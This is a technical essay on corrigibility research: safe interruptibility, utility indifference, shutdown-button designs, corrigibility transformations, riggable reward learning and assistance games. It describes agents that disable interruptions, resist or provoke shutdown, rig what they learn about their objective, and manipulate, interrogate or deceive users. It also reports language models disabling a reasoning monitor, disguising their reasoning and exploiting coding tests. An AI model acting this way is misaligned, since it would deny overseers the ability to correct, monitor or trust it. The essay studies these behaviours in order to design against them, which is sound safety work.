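The TI-ignoring design adapts an idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safe interruptibility, which concerns agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to test for this property. To reach its goal, the agent must cross a tile where it may be interrupted. It can disable the interruption by first taking a detour to press a button, but a safely interruptible agent does not do this.

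Whether a model-free agent presses the button can depend on a small detail of its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate a value Q for each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(next state, the action taken there)

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a of Q(next state, a)

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, overseers halt the agent on the tile half the time, and the detour reduces the reward by 0.2. For simplicity, ignore the discount and treat a halt as an action that the agent took. Sarsa averages over the actions taken on the tile and learns that the direct route is worth about 0.5. The detour is worth 0.8, so the agent presses the button. Q-learning uses only the value of the best action on the tile, which leads to the goal, so it values the direct route at 1 and the agent leaves the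 button alone.

This works only if an interruption replaces the agent's action. If the agent instead recorded that it chose to move forward but stayed where it was, Q-learning would treat the halt as part of the environment, and the agent would learn to press the button too.

The formal definition of safe interruptibility, which *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates, allows the probability of obeying an interruption to rise towards 1 as learning proceeds, provided it rises slowly enough for the agent to keep learning. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns would eventually be optimal in a world without further interruptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit of learning, so it does not show that an arbitrary deployed agent will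 be indifferent to interruption.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and colleagues prove their results about the two designs under three assumptions, which they say would be easy to miss without a causal diagram. If all three hold, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function as long as the first and third assumptions hold.

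Judging future plans by the present objective assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if other people or machines can read the function and respond to it. An agent might then rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Omohundro gives a more hostile example, in which an agent adds a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms itself, and shows this desire to its rivals to deter them. In both cases the change furthers the agent's present objective, so judging plans by that objective doesn't prevent it.

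**The reward function is uninformative about the world.** Knowing the function must not help the agent predict what will happen next. If it does help, a TI-considering agent may alter its function as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if it assumes its future self won't see the later reward functions.

**The reward function depends only on states.** It must not reward the agent for having a particular reward function. Omohundro describes a utility function that counts how long the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. An agent that judges plans by this function would overwrite the stored one, because that is the best way to maximise it. He considers this too obscure for anyone to build, but a well-meaning designer could still break the assumption. For example, a bonus for having whatever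 function the user last approved would give the agent a reason to influence both the function and the approval.

These conditions will often hold only in part. Publishing an agent's objective, for example, weakens the first condition, and the designers have to judge how much people's responses to the published objective could matter to the agent.

### The same choice for the world model

If the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, retraining the world model can have the same effect as changing the reward function, because the new model may encode the same belief differently. A function that used to reward the agent for moving a diamond into the goal area might then reward it for keeping the diamond out.

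A TI-considering agent can foresee this. Everitt and colleagues show that it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, even if a new one would make better predictions. It could also protect its objective by ensuring that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function.

If its reward function is fixed, its model is private, and it assumes that its future self won't treat the new model as evidence about the world, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future models, so it will let the retraining go ahead. But in the diamond example, it will then start keeping the diamond out of the goal area, so the designers have to check the reward function each time they retrain. They can also combine the two designs, for instance by building an agent that protects its world model and ignores changes to its reward function.

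### Compensating the agent for a change

A TI-ignoring agent leaves the change to its objective out of its plans. Another approach, called utility indifference, keeps the agent's predictions accurate and alters what it gains or loses from the change.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with an AI that people can blow up if it misbehaves. Normally the AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives first. Armstrong's solution uses a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that determines whether the detonation signal gets through. For worlds where it does, the AI's utility u becomes

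v(world) = u(world) − (average u if the signal gets through) + (average u if it does not)

Both averages cover worlds with the same history up to the chance event. If the AI expects utility 0 when the signal gets through and 10 when it doesn't, the adjusted value of being blown up is 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. The AI then values both outcomes equally, and engineers can make it almost certain that the signal will get through. They don't have to understand u in detail or give the AI a false belief.

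Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies the idea to changes of objective. When an agent that has been maximising u receives a signal to maximise v, its new objective is

U = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change does not happen) + C

where C is a constant left over from earlier changes. Suppose u counts chess wins and v counts checkers wins. The agent expects 10 more chess wins if it continues as it is, or 4 checkers wins if it switches. Ignoring C, its expected total after switching is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, so it has no reason to resist or encourage the switch. Once it has switched, the last three terms are fixed numbers, and it can raise its total only by winning at checkers. Armstrong proves that such an agent maximises u before the change and v after it.

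The agent is indifferent only to changes made in the way its program allows, so it will still resist other attempts to alter its values. It also has no incentive to prepare for the new objective. If it studied checkers beforehand and raised its expected wins from 4 to 7, the subtracted term would also rise to 7. It would even ruin its prospects at checkers for a tiny gain at chess. Armstrong says indifference requires this, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

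### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They studied the simplest intervention, a shutdown button, and proposed five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
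2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It creates helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

They reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from deception has a reason to look for forms of it that the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

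Rewarding shutdown doesn't work either unless the reward is exactly right. If it is too low, the agent will use resources to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will use resources to get it pressed. An agent that can't reach the button might do harm to make people press it. Thorstad describes a more general theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares about what happens and not about whether it has interfered with the button.

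Soares and colleagues therefore tried a version of utility indifference. Let U_N be the normal utility function, U_S the one that rewards shutdown, and a₁ the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press the button. If someone presses it, the agent receives U_S plus a compensating term:

f(a₁) = E(U_N | no press; a₁) − E(U_S | press; a₁)

The first part makes up for the normal utility the agent loses by shutting down. The second part cancels what the agent expects to gain from shutdown. The expected total is then E(U_N | no press; a₁), whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent shuts down on command and will not give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press.

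However, it won't pay anything to keep the button working either. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Machines that obey the button give U_N = 100, while machines that ignore it are slightly quicker to build and give U_N = 101. If someone presses the button, obedient machines give U_S = 0 and disobedient ones give U_S = −1,000. The compensated values after a press are

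Obedient machines: 0 + (100 − 0) = 100

Disobedient machines: −1,000 + (101 + 1,000) = 101

The agent builds the disobedient machines because the compensation cancels the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues think this fault is hard to fix, since the method achieves indifference by cancelling such differences. They credit Armstrong's own version with avoiding the fault, although Armstrong's paper says only that a small adjustment may resolve it.

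They call the second fault managing the news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent utility 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(U_N | no press) is 10, and the agent builds the arm. If the agent could not easily press the button itself, it might commit to destructive behaviour after any bad luck so that people would shut it down.

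Armstrong's 2010 formula gives a different result here because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the chance event. After tails, the compensation would be 0, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm. But an agent using this formula still acts as if the signal will never get through. It would accept a bet that wins 1 if the signal fails and loses 100 if it gets through, because the compensation covers the loss.

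### Goals that accept updates

Soares and colleagues left the problem open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) rules out one approach by proving that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted sum meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can either shut down and receive 0 for ever, or replace all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. The second option is the tampering action that standard reward maximisers tend to choose.

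Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids this obstacle by giving the agent a goal that covers only its current action. The method first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, which makes it pointless to spend effort on preventing updates. It then rewards the agent for each action as though it had refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

Reward for an action = Q(state, action while refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts

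Here Q is the action's expected long-term value under the original goal. Hudson illustrates this with a gridworld like the one Leike and colleagues used to test interruptibility. With invented values and δ = 1, the agent's options are as follows.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
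| Press the disabling button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the disabling button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The agent now goes directly to its target and accepts a shutdown request if one arrives. Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible if the goal doesn't assign value to the agent having a particular goal. Until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal, provided that the effects of its actions don't depend on which goal it has.

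Like the TI-ignoring agent, this one chooses actions as if its original goal will continue. It has no incentive to block updates if doing so has any downside, but it is indifferent if there is none. Hudson's formal definition of corrigibility does not require the agent to preserve shutdown behaviour in its successors. An extension of the method penalises the creation of agents that aren't corrigible, but it relies on designers being able to list the actions that create them. Such a list would be hard to compile for an agent that can write software.

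Hudson also compared the method with simpler training schemes in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. The transformation usually produced this behaviour, while standard training, extra rewards for updates and a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit it picked. Large rewards for updates worked about as well as the transformation in this case, although they often led the agent to go out of its way to get updated.

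An experiment with three language models used only prompts. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal of passing the tests and knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models still exploited the tests 92.2% of the time, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction and leaves the original goal in place.

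## Agents that learn their objective and can bias the lesson

An agent that protects its present objective is only as good as that objective, and designers often can't write a good one in advance. Dewey's answer, in *Learning What to Value*, was to let the agent learn it. The designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence for each one. The agent, which Dewey calls a value learner, updates the candidates' probabilities as it gains experience and averages over them when it acts:

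V(a) = sum over h of P(h | a) · [sum over U of P(U | h) · U(h)]

Here h is a complete history, P(h | a) is the probability that action a leads to h, and P(U | h) is the probability that the learning rule assigns to utility function U after h.

For example, a household robot might not know whether its owner wants it to cook or to wash the floor. It has a reason to ask, because the answer lets it do the right job. However, the robot's actions affect which history occurs, and therefore which utility function it ends up with, so it may also have a reason to look for evidence favouring whichever objective is easier to satisfy.

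### Deciding whether to ask

Armstrong worked through this risk in 2015 with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, a choice he took from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent gives each option a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, whose answer it will accept.

Suppose the agent judges its future by its present half-and-half values, as a current-reward-function agent would. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time, and it values each result at half weight:

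- Ask: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1
- Don't ask: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent prefers not to find out what it should do. A value learner avoids this mistake by scoring each history with the probabilities it will hold at the end of that history. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the value learner asks.

But suppose the value learner has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks now, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay at half and half, and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it causes three deaths without asking. The agent can predict the answer, but its learning rule changes its values only when it hears the answer. If cakes were the easier option, the same agent would give up some utility to hear the programmer say "cake".

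Armstrong suggests that an agent that learns from people's answers could also use subtler methods, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or wording its questions to lead them to a particular reply. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it, and defines the properties that the learning process needs if the agent is to have no such influence. A reward function R scores a complete history h, and a learning process is any rule that gives each R a probability P(R | h) after that history. This definition even includes a rule that lets the agent write down its own reward function.

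- A process is riggable if the agent can shift its expected result by its choice of actions.
- It is unriggable if no choice of actions can do so.
- It is uninfluenceable if it consists of learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change.

To put this in symbols, write μ for a possible environment and P(μ | h) for the agent's belief in it after history h. A process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and h

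P(R | h) = sum over μ of η(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can affect what it finds out about μ, but they do not appear in η. For unriggability, let e(h) be the average reward function after history h, with each R weighted by P(R | h). A process is unriggable if, from every partial history g,

sum over h of P(h | g, π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that reasons correctly can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. If it thinks a "yes" and a "no" are equally likely, asking will move its probability of "yes" from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, which still average 0.5.

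Not every paper uses these terms in the same way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a setting "uninfluenceable" when nothing the AI does can alter how a person's preferences would naturally develop. This is a property of the person, whereas Armstrong and colleagues use the term for a property of the agent's learning process.

### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing a career. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because reward is easier to earn through banking. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. This learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

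| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child discovers it by asking either of them. But a child that knows they disagree learns nothing by asking. It chooses its reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and it will ask the mother to get a reward of 10 instead of 1.

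When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't make "banker" more probable by choosing one parent over the other. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that banking is right after asking the mother, or that medicine is right after asking the father. The rule η would have to give both reward functions a probability of 1 in that world, which is impossible. The child's choice therefore affects the result, even though the child can't predict how.

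This kind of unriggability is fragile because it requires the two ways the parents can disagree to be exactly equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* shows how easily new information can make them unequal. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she would say "banker". Asking her now leads to 10 for certain, while asking the father leads to an average of 5.5, so the process is now riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the child would learn both parents' answers from the diary and would gain nothing by choosing which parent to ask.

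### An agent that arranges to lose at chess

An agent can reverse what it learns from an unriggable process even without getting new information. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess. After heads, it plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and has the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

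The agent has a 1/2 probability of ending up with white's reward function whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins. If the agent would win half its games by trying to win, and can lose nearly all of them on purpose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to almost 1. The swap changes which reward function goes with which side, but not the average reward function.

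Armstrong found a similar gap in his 2015 paper. Suppose the cake-or-death agent will be able to make either three of the easier thing or one of the harder thing, and will learn which is which before it acts. It plans to make three of the easier thing, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the harder thing is the right choice. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the harder thing, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the message makes neither cake nor death more likely to be right overall.

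He therefore proposed a stronger condition, that no action may change the probability of a utility function given any fact. The chess agent's swap violates this condition because, given that the coin lands heads, white's reward function has probability 1 without the swap and 0 with it.

### How far the two properties coincide

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. The new environments give every observation the same probability as before, and the same behavior is optimal under either process.

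*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a thought experiment in which a ghost has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are now only two possible worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, so the child learns a fact about the world by asking. But the child has the same chance of hearing each answer as it did when the parents' answers were independent, so it can't tell from experience which situation it is in.

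Another construction keeps the four original worlds and changes the reward functions. Write R_B for the banker function and R_D for the doctor function. Where both parents would say "banker", the correct function becomes 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D. Where they disagree, it becomes 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know which of these worlds it is in, so it averages them:

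1/2 × (3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + 1/2 × (1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

The algebra works, but no parent who says "banker" means that success as a doctor should count against the child. The theorem proves that an uninfluenceable description exists but does not guarantee that it matches what anyone intended. It also does not help the designers of the chess agent. Their process is unriggable, so it too has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Optimal behaviour is the same under both, so the agent would still make the swap and lose on purpose. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the 2020 paper, the enlarged set may need to include impossible environments.

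### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes can lead an agent to make choices that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| | Banker reward function | Doctor reward function | Function the child ends up with | Reward received |
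|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher than asking the mother under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because it uses the banker function to score asking her, which gives 9, and the doctor function to score asking the father, which gives 1.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if another policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the learning process could produce. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent do it. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mix of two functions becomes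 a half-and-half mix of their replacements.

The proof constructs a case much like the child's. If a process is riggable, at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different average reward functions. After the relabelling, the function that results from taking a assigns 1 to a and 2 to b, while the function that results from taking b assigns −1 to a and 0 to b. Both functions rate b higher by 1, but the agent takes a because it then receives 1 instead of 0.

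Not every riggable agent makes such sacrifices. With the original rewards and no penalty for asking the mother, the child sacrifices nothing. But the theorem shows that when a process is riggable, only the particular rewards involved can prevent such sacrifices, so designers who don't yet know what the agent will learn can't count on avoiding them.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example with trained agents in a gridworld four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Some money, worth 10 under the banker function, is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, is directly south. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and if it visits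 neither, it keeps an equal mix of the two. An episode ends when the agent collects either object or walks into a wall.

The researchers compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one, training each 1,000 times with Q-learning. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The counterfactual agent's reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her, whether or not it actually goes.

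| What the parents would say | Standard agent's plan | Nominal reward | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visit the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Visit the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

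The standard agent goes to ask the mother even when it knows she is certain to say "banker". Going to her and then to the money takes five steps, for a reward of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Going straight to the money takes one step, but the agent would then score it with the half-and-half mix of the two reward functions, for a nominal 4.9. The direct route earns 0.4 more under both reward functions, so asking is another case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

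If both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking either. Visiting the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Without an answer, the agent values the money at half of 10, so taking it earns a nominal 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct reward function, it gets nothing for the money and loses 0.1 for the step. The process is riggable even though the parents agree, because its half-and-half default conflicts with what the agent already knows.

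With all four combinations equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is closer. He will say "banker" half the time, leading to 9.7 after three steps, and "doctor" half the time, leading to 0.7, for a nominal average of 5.2. To find the true average, we need to score each combination by the mother's answer:

- Both say "banker": the agent takes the money and gets 9.7.
- Both say "doctor": it takes the stethoscope and gets 0.7.
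- The father says "banker" and the mother "doctor": it takes the money and gets −0.3.
- The father says "doctor" and the mother "banker": it takes the stethoscope and gets −0.3.

The average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45. This loss depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had chosen the father, the agent would have scored 5.2. A version in *reward function learning the learning process* doesn't need such a decision. In it, a robot can ask an adult or an infant who answers at random, and it asks the infant because the infant is one square closer. The process is unriggable, since the robot can't predict either answer, but it gives the robot no incentive to prefer the adult's answer.

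The same post describes a robot that can choose its own objective by pushing a lever. The robot first cooks two pizzas, then walks over and sets the lever to "cooking". The walk produces no more pizza, and its only purpose is to make the pizzas already cooked count toward the robot's objective.

### Rules that only look like learning

A learning process can be riggable even when it looks like an agent updating a proper prior on evidence. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that somebody has tossed and left on a rock. The agent starts at 50–50 between heads and tails, and will believe whatever it sees when it reaches the coin in an hour. The process is riggable because the agent can turn the coin over before its last look.

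A careful learning rule can also be worse than a careless one, because it can be easier for the agent to bias. Suppose an agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one honest and one who always lies. If it asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it may well get the wrong objective, but it does learn a fact about the world. If it must instead be certain which guard is honest before accepting that guard's answer, it can avoid an answer it expects to dislike by stopping its investigation at 99% certainty. A more powerful agent could take control of the honest guard before asking.

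In the discussion of *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, the researcher Rohin Shah argues that an agent can't rig its learning if it acts optimally under a prior over a fixed, unknown reward function. Armstrong agrees, as long as the prior is about something the agent can't influence. He gives the counterexample of a rule that starts with equal probabilities for cake and death and updates on what the programmer says.

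The two positions are compatible because they give the programmer's words different roles. If the words are evidence of what the programmer already wanted, an agent that forces the programmer to say "death" learns nothing, just as Hibbard's agent learns nothing from a photograph it has taped to its own camera. If the words themselves determine the objective, the agent can change its objective by forcing the programmer to say them. Designers who want the agent to treat words as evidence have to give it a model of how people's wishes lead to their words, and mistakes in that model would mislead even an agent that can't bias what it learns.

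An uninfluenceable process can also have a terrible result. "Learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" meets the definition, and so does keeping a fixed reward function and learning nothing. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change that reward function, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property doesn't deserve its name. It seems fairer to conclude, more narrowly, that the property protects only the choice of reward function. The agent may still manipulate people if the chosen function rewards it for doing so.

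### Correction while the agent is running

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their own recommendation is hard to follow, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People decide on changes after seeing what the agent does, so the agent can influence their decisions through what it does and what it lets them see. To avoid this, designers would have to specify a great deal rigorously in advance. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" would require them to define "ask" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply.

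A small design oversight can let an agent bias what it learns about its objective. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot rewarded for admitting entitled users to the private part of a forum. Users prove they are entitled by giving a password. If the bot can only request and check passwords, it can't influence what it learns. If it can also write its own messages, it has a reason to tell users the password while nominally asking for it.

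Designers would lose a lot by giving up live correction, because finding and fixing mistakes is one of the main reasons to learn a reward function during use. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that designers who must specify a reward function once are clearly worse off than those who can keep updating it as the agent interacts with them. David Silver and Richard Sutton, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, go further and suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment. For example, it could turn the request "improve my fitness" into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the conversation helps to determine the score, the agent may gain by steering the user towards a goal that is easy to score well on.

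One compromise is to tolerate a little rigging. *reward function learning the learning process* calls for research on measuring and controlling it, and Armstrong and colleagues ask whether some processes might be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. How much rigging is safe depends on what the agent can gain from it. With the child's rewards of 10 and 1, raising the probability of "banker" by one percentage point increases the expected reward by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, which is less than the penalty for one step in the gridworld. If the reward for banking were 10,000, the same shift would add about 100, and the agent would have a strong incentive to cause it.

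## Putting the learned objective beyond the agent's influence

An agent can bias what it learns about its objective only if its actions help determine what it learns. Three designs try to remove that influence. In direct learning, the objective is a fixed fact about what people want, and anything they say or do is only evidence of it. A counterfactual agent pursues the objective that people would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy. A consistency-preserving agent learns its objective from rewards but is not allowed to take actions that would make those rewards misleading.

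### Human input as evidence

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching what the human does. The robot's goal is always to get the human what they want. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Later papers call these games assistance games.

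Everitt and colleagues classify this design as direct learning and apply it to their board of rocks and diamonds. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants only diamonds or only rocks, and the board has two rocks and one diamond. Until it knows more, every object has an expected value of zero, because it is as likely to count +1 as −1. If the agent asks a trustworthy user, it can then earn 1 per step by collecting the diamond or 2 per step by collecting the rocks:

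- Don't ask: 0
- Ask: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5
- Force the user to say "rocks": 0

A forced answer is worthless because the user would have given it in either case, so the agent still doesn't know what to collect. An agent whose objective was whatever the user said would value the forced answer at 2 and prefer it to asking. The direct learner goes to the user as soon as possible and ignores sources it knows are unreliable.

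The general result follows from a causal diagram in which the intended reward function affects both the reward and the user's input, but the input can affect later rewards only by changing what the agent does. The agent's only possible reason to influence the input is therefore to make it more informative about the intended reward function. This result requires the three assumptions behind current-reward-function optimisation, applied to the user's input instead of the reward function.

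### The link between behaviour and preference

To learn from what people do, the agent needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each human action for each preference the human might have. It can't learn this rule by comparing actions with true preferences, because it never observes the preferences. So the designers have to supply the rule, and Everitt and colleagues regard this as the design's main difficulty.

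A common assumption is that people act as experts who pursue their goals efficiently and ignore the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that people have a reason to violate this assumption. In their example, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ.

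Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit the two choices have equal value, since 92 staples are worth 92 × (1 − 41/92) = 51, the same as 51 of each.

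The expert assumption can also leave people unable to correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At a certain point, the first shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top. Someone who wants the first shape always chooses the side, and an expert who wants the second does so half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for the first shape, then after seeing a block placed at the side it becomes

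b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.3, the result is 0.46, so the robot still builds the second shape. Placing the block on top would only reinforce the robot's mistake. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot get the robot to build the first shape, wherever they place the next block.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot avoids this by assuming that the person knows it is watching. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the first shape. They prove that this reasoning gives the best joint strategy in games where people can signal each goal with a distinct action. The reasoning requires a stronger assumption about people, because a user who isn't trying to communicate may place a block at the side for no reason. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least becomes more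 responsive to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

Real behaviour may be far from either assumption. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without having seen the plan. They compared eight models of the player. Two models trained only to build efficiently predicted real players' actions poorly and worked much faster than people do. Models that imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted actions much better. Recordings can therefore replace some of the designers' guesswork. But the researchers knew the players' goals in these sessions because they had assigned them, and nobody has such a record of what people want in general.

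*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further, pointing out that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If no value of θ describes what someone wants, more evidence will only make the agent more confident in a wrong description.

### Better evidence by unwelcome means

The guarantee for direct learning allows the agent to seek information, and some ways of getting it are objectionable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. On the board of rocks and diamonds, knowing the user's preference is worth 1.5 per step, or 150 over 100 steps. If the harm to the user is 200, a direct learner that understands this will not interrogate them, because it is trying to maximise what the user really values. But the agent can only take the harm into account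 if its candidate reward functions include it, and functions that count only rocks and diamonds do not.

An assistant that fully shares its user's goals may still have a reason to mislead the user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both machines have ordinary processors, so if the assistant described them accurately, her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant therefore disguises one of them as a graphics machine. It learns from her choice which kind of processor she prefers, and uses this when it later schedules a job for her.

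Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to interfere if exchanging unlimited messages takes neither side any time or effort. They warn that real communication takes both and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other. An assistant with thousands of decisions to make can't ask about all of them, so the incentive to interfere may remain even where it can send text messages.

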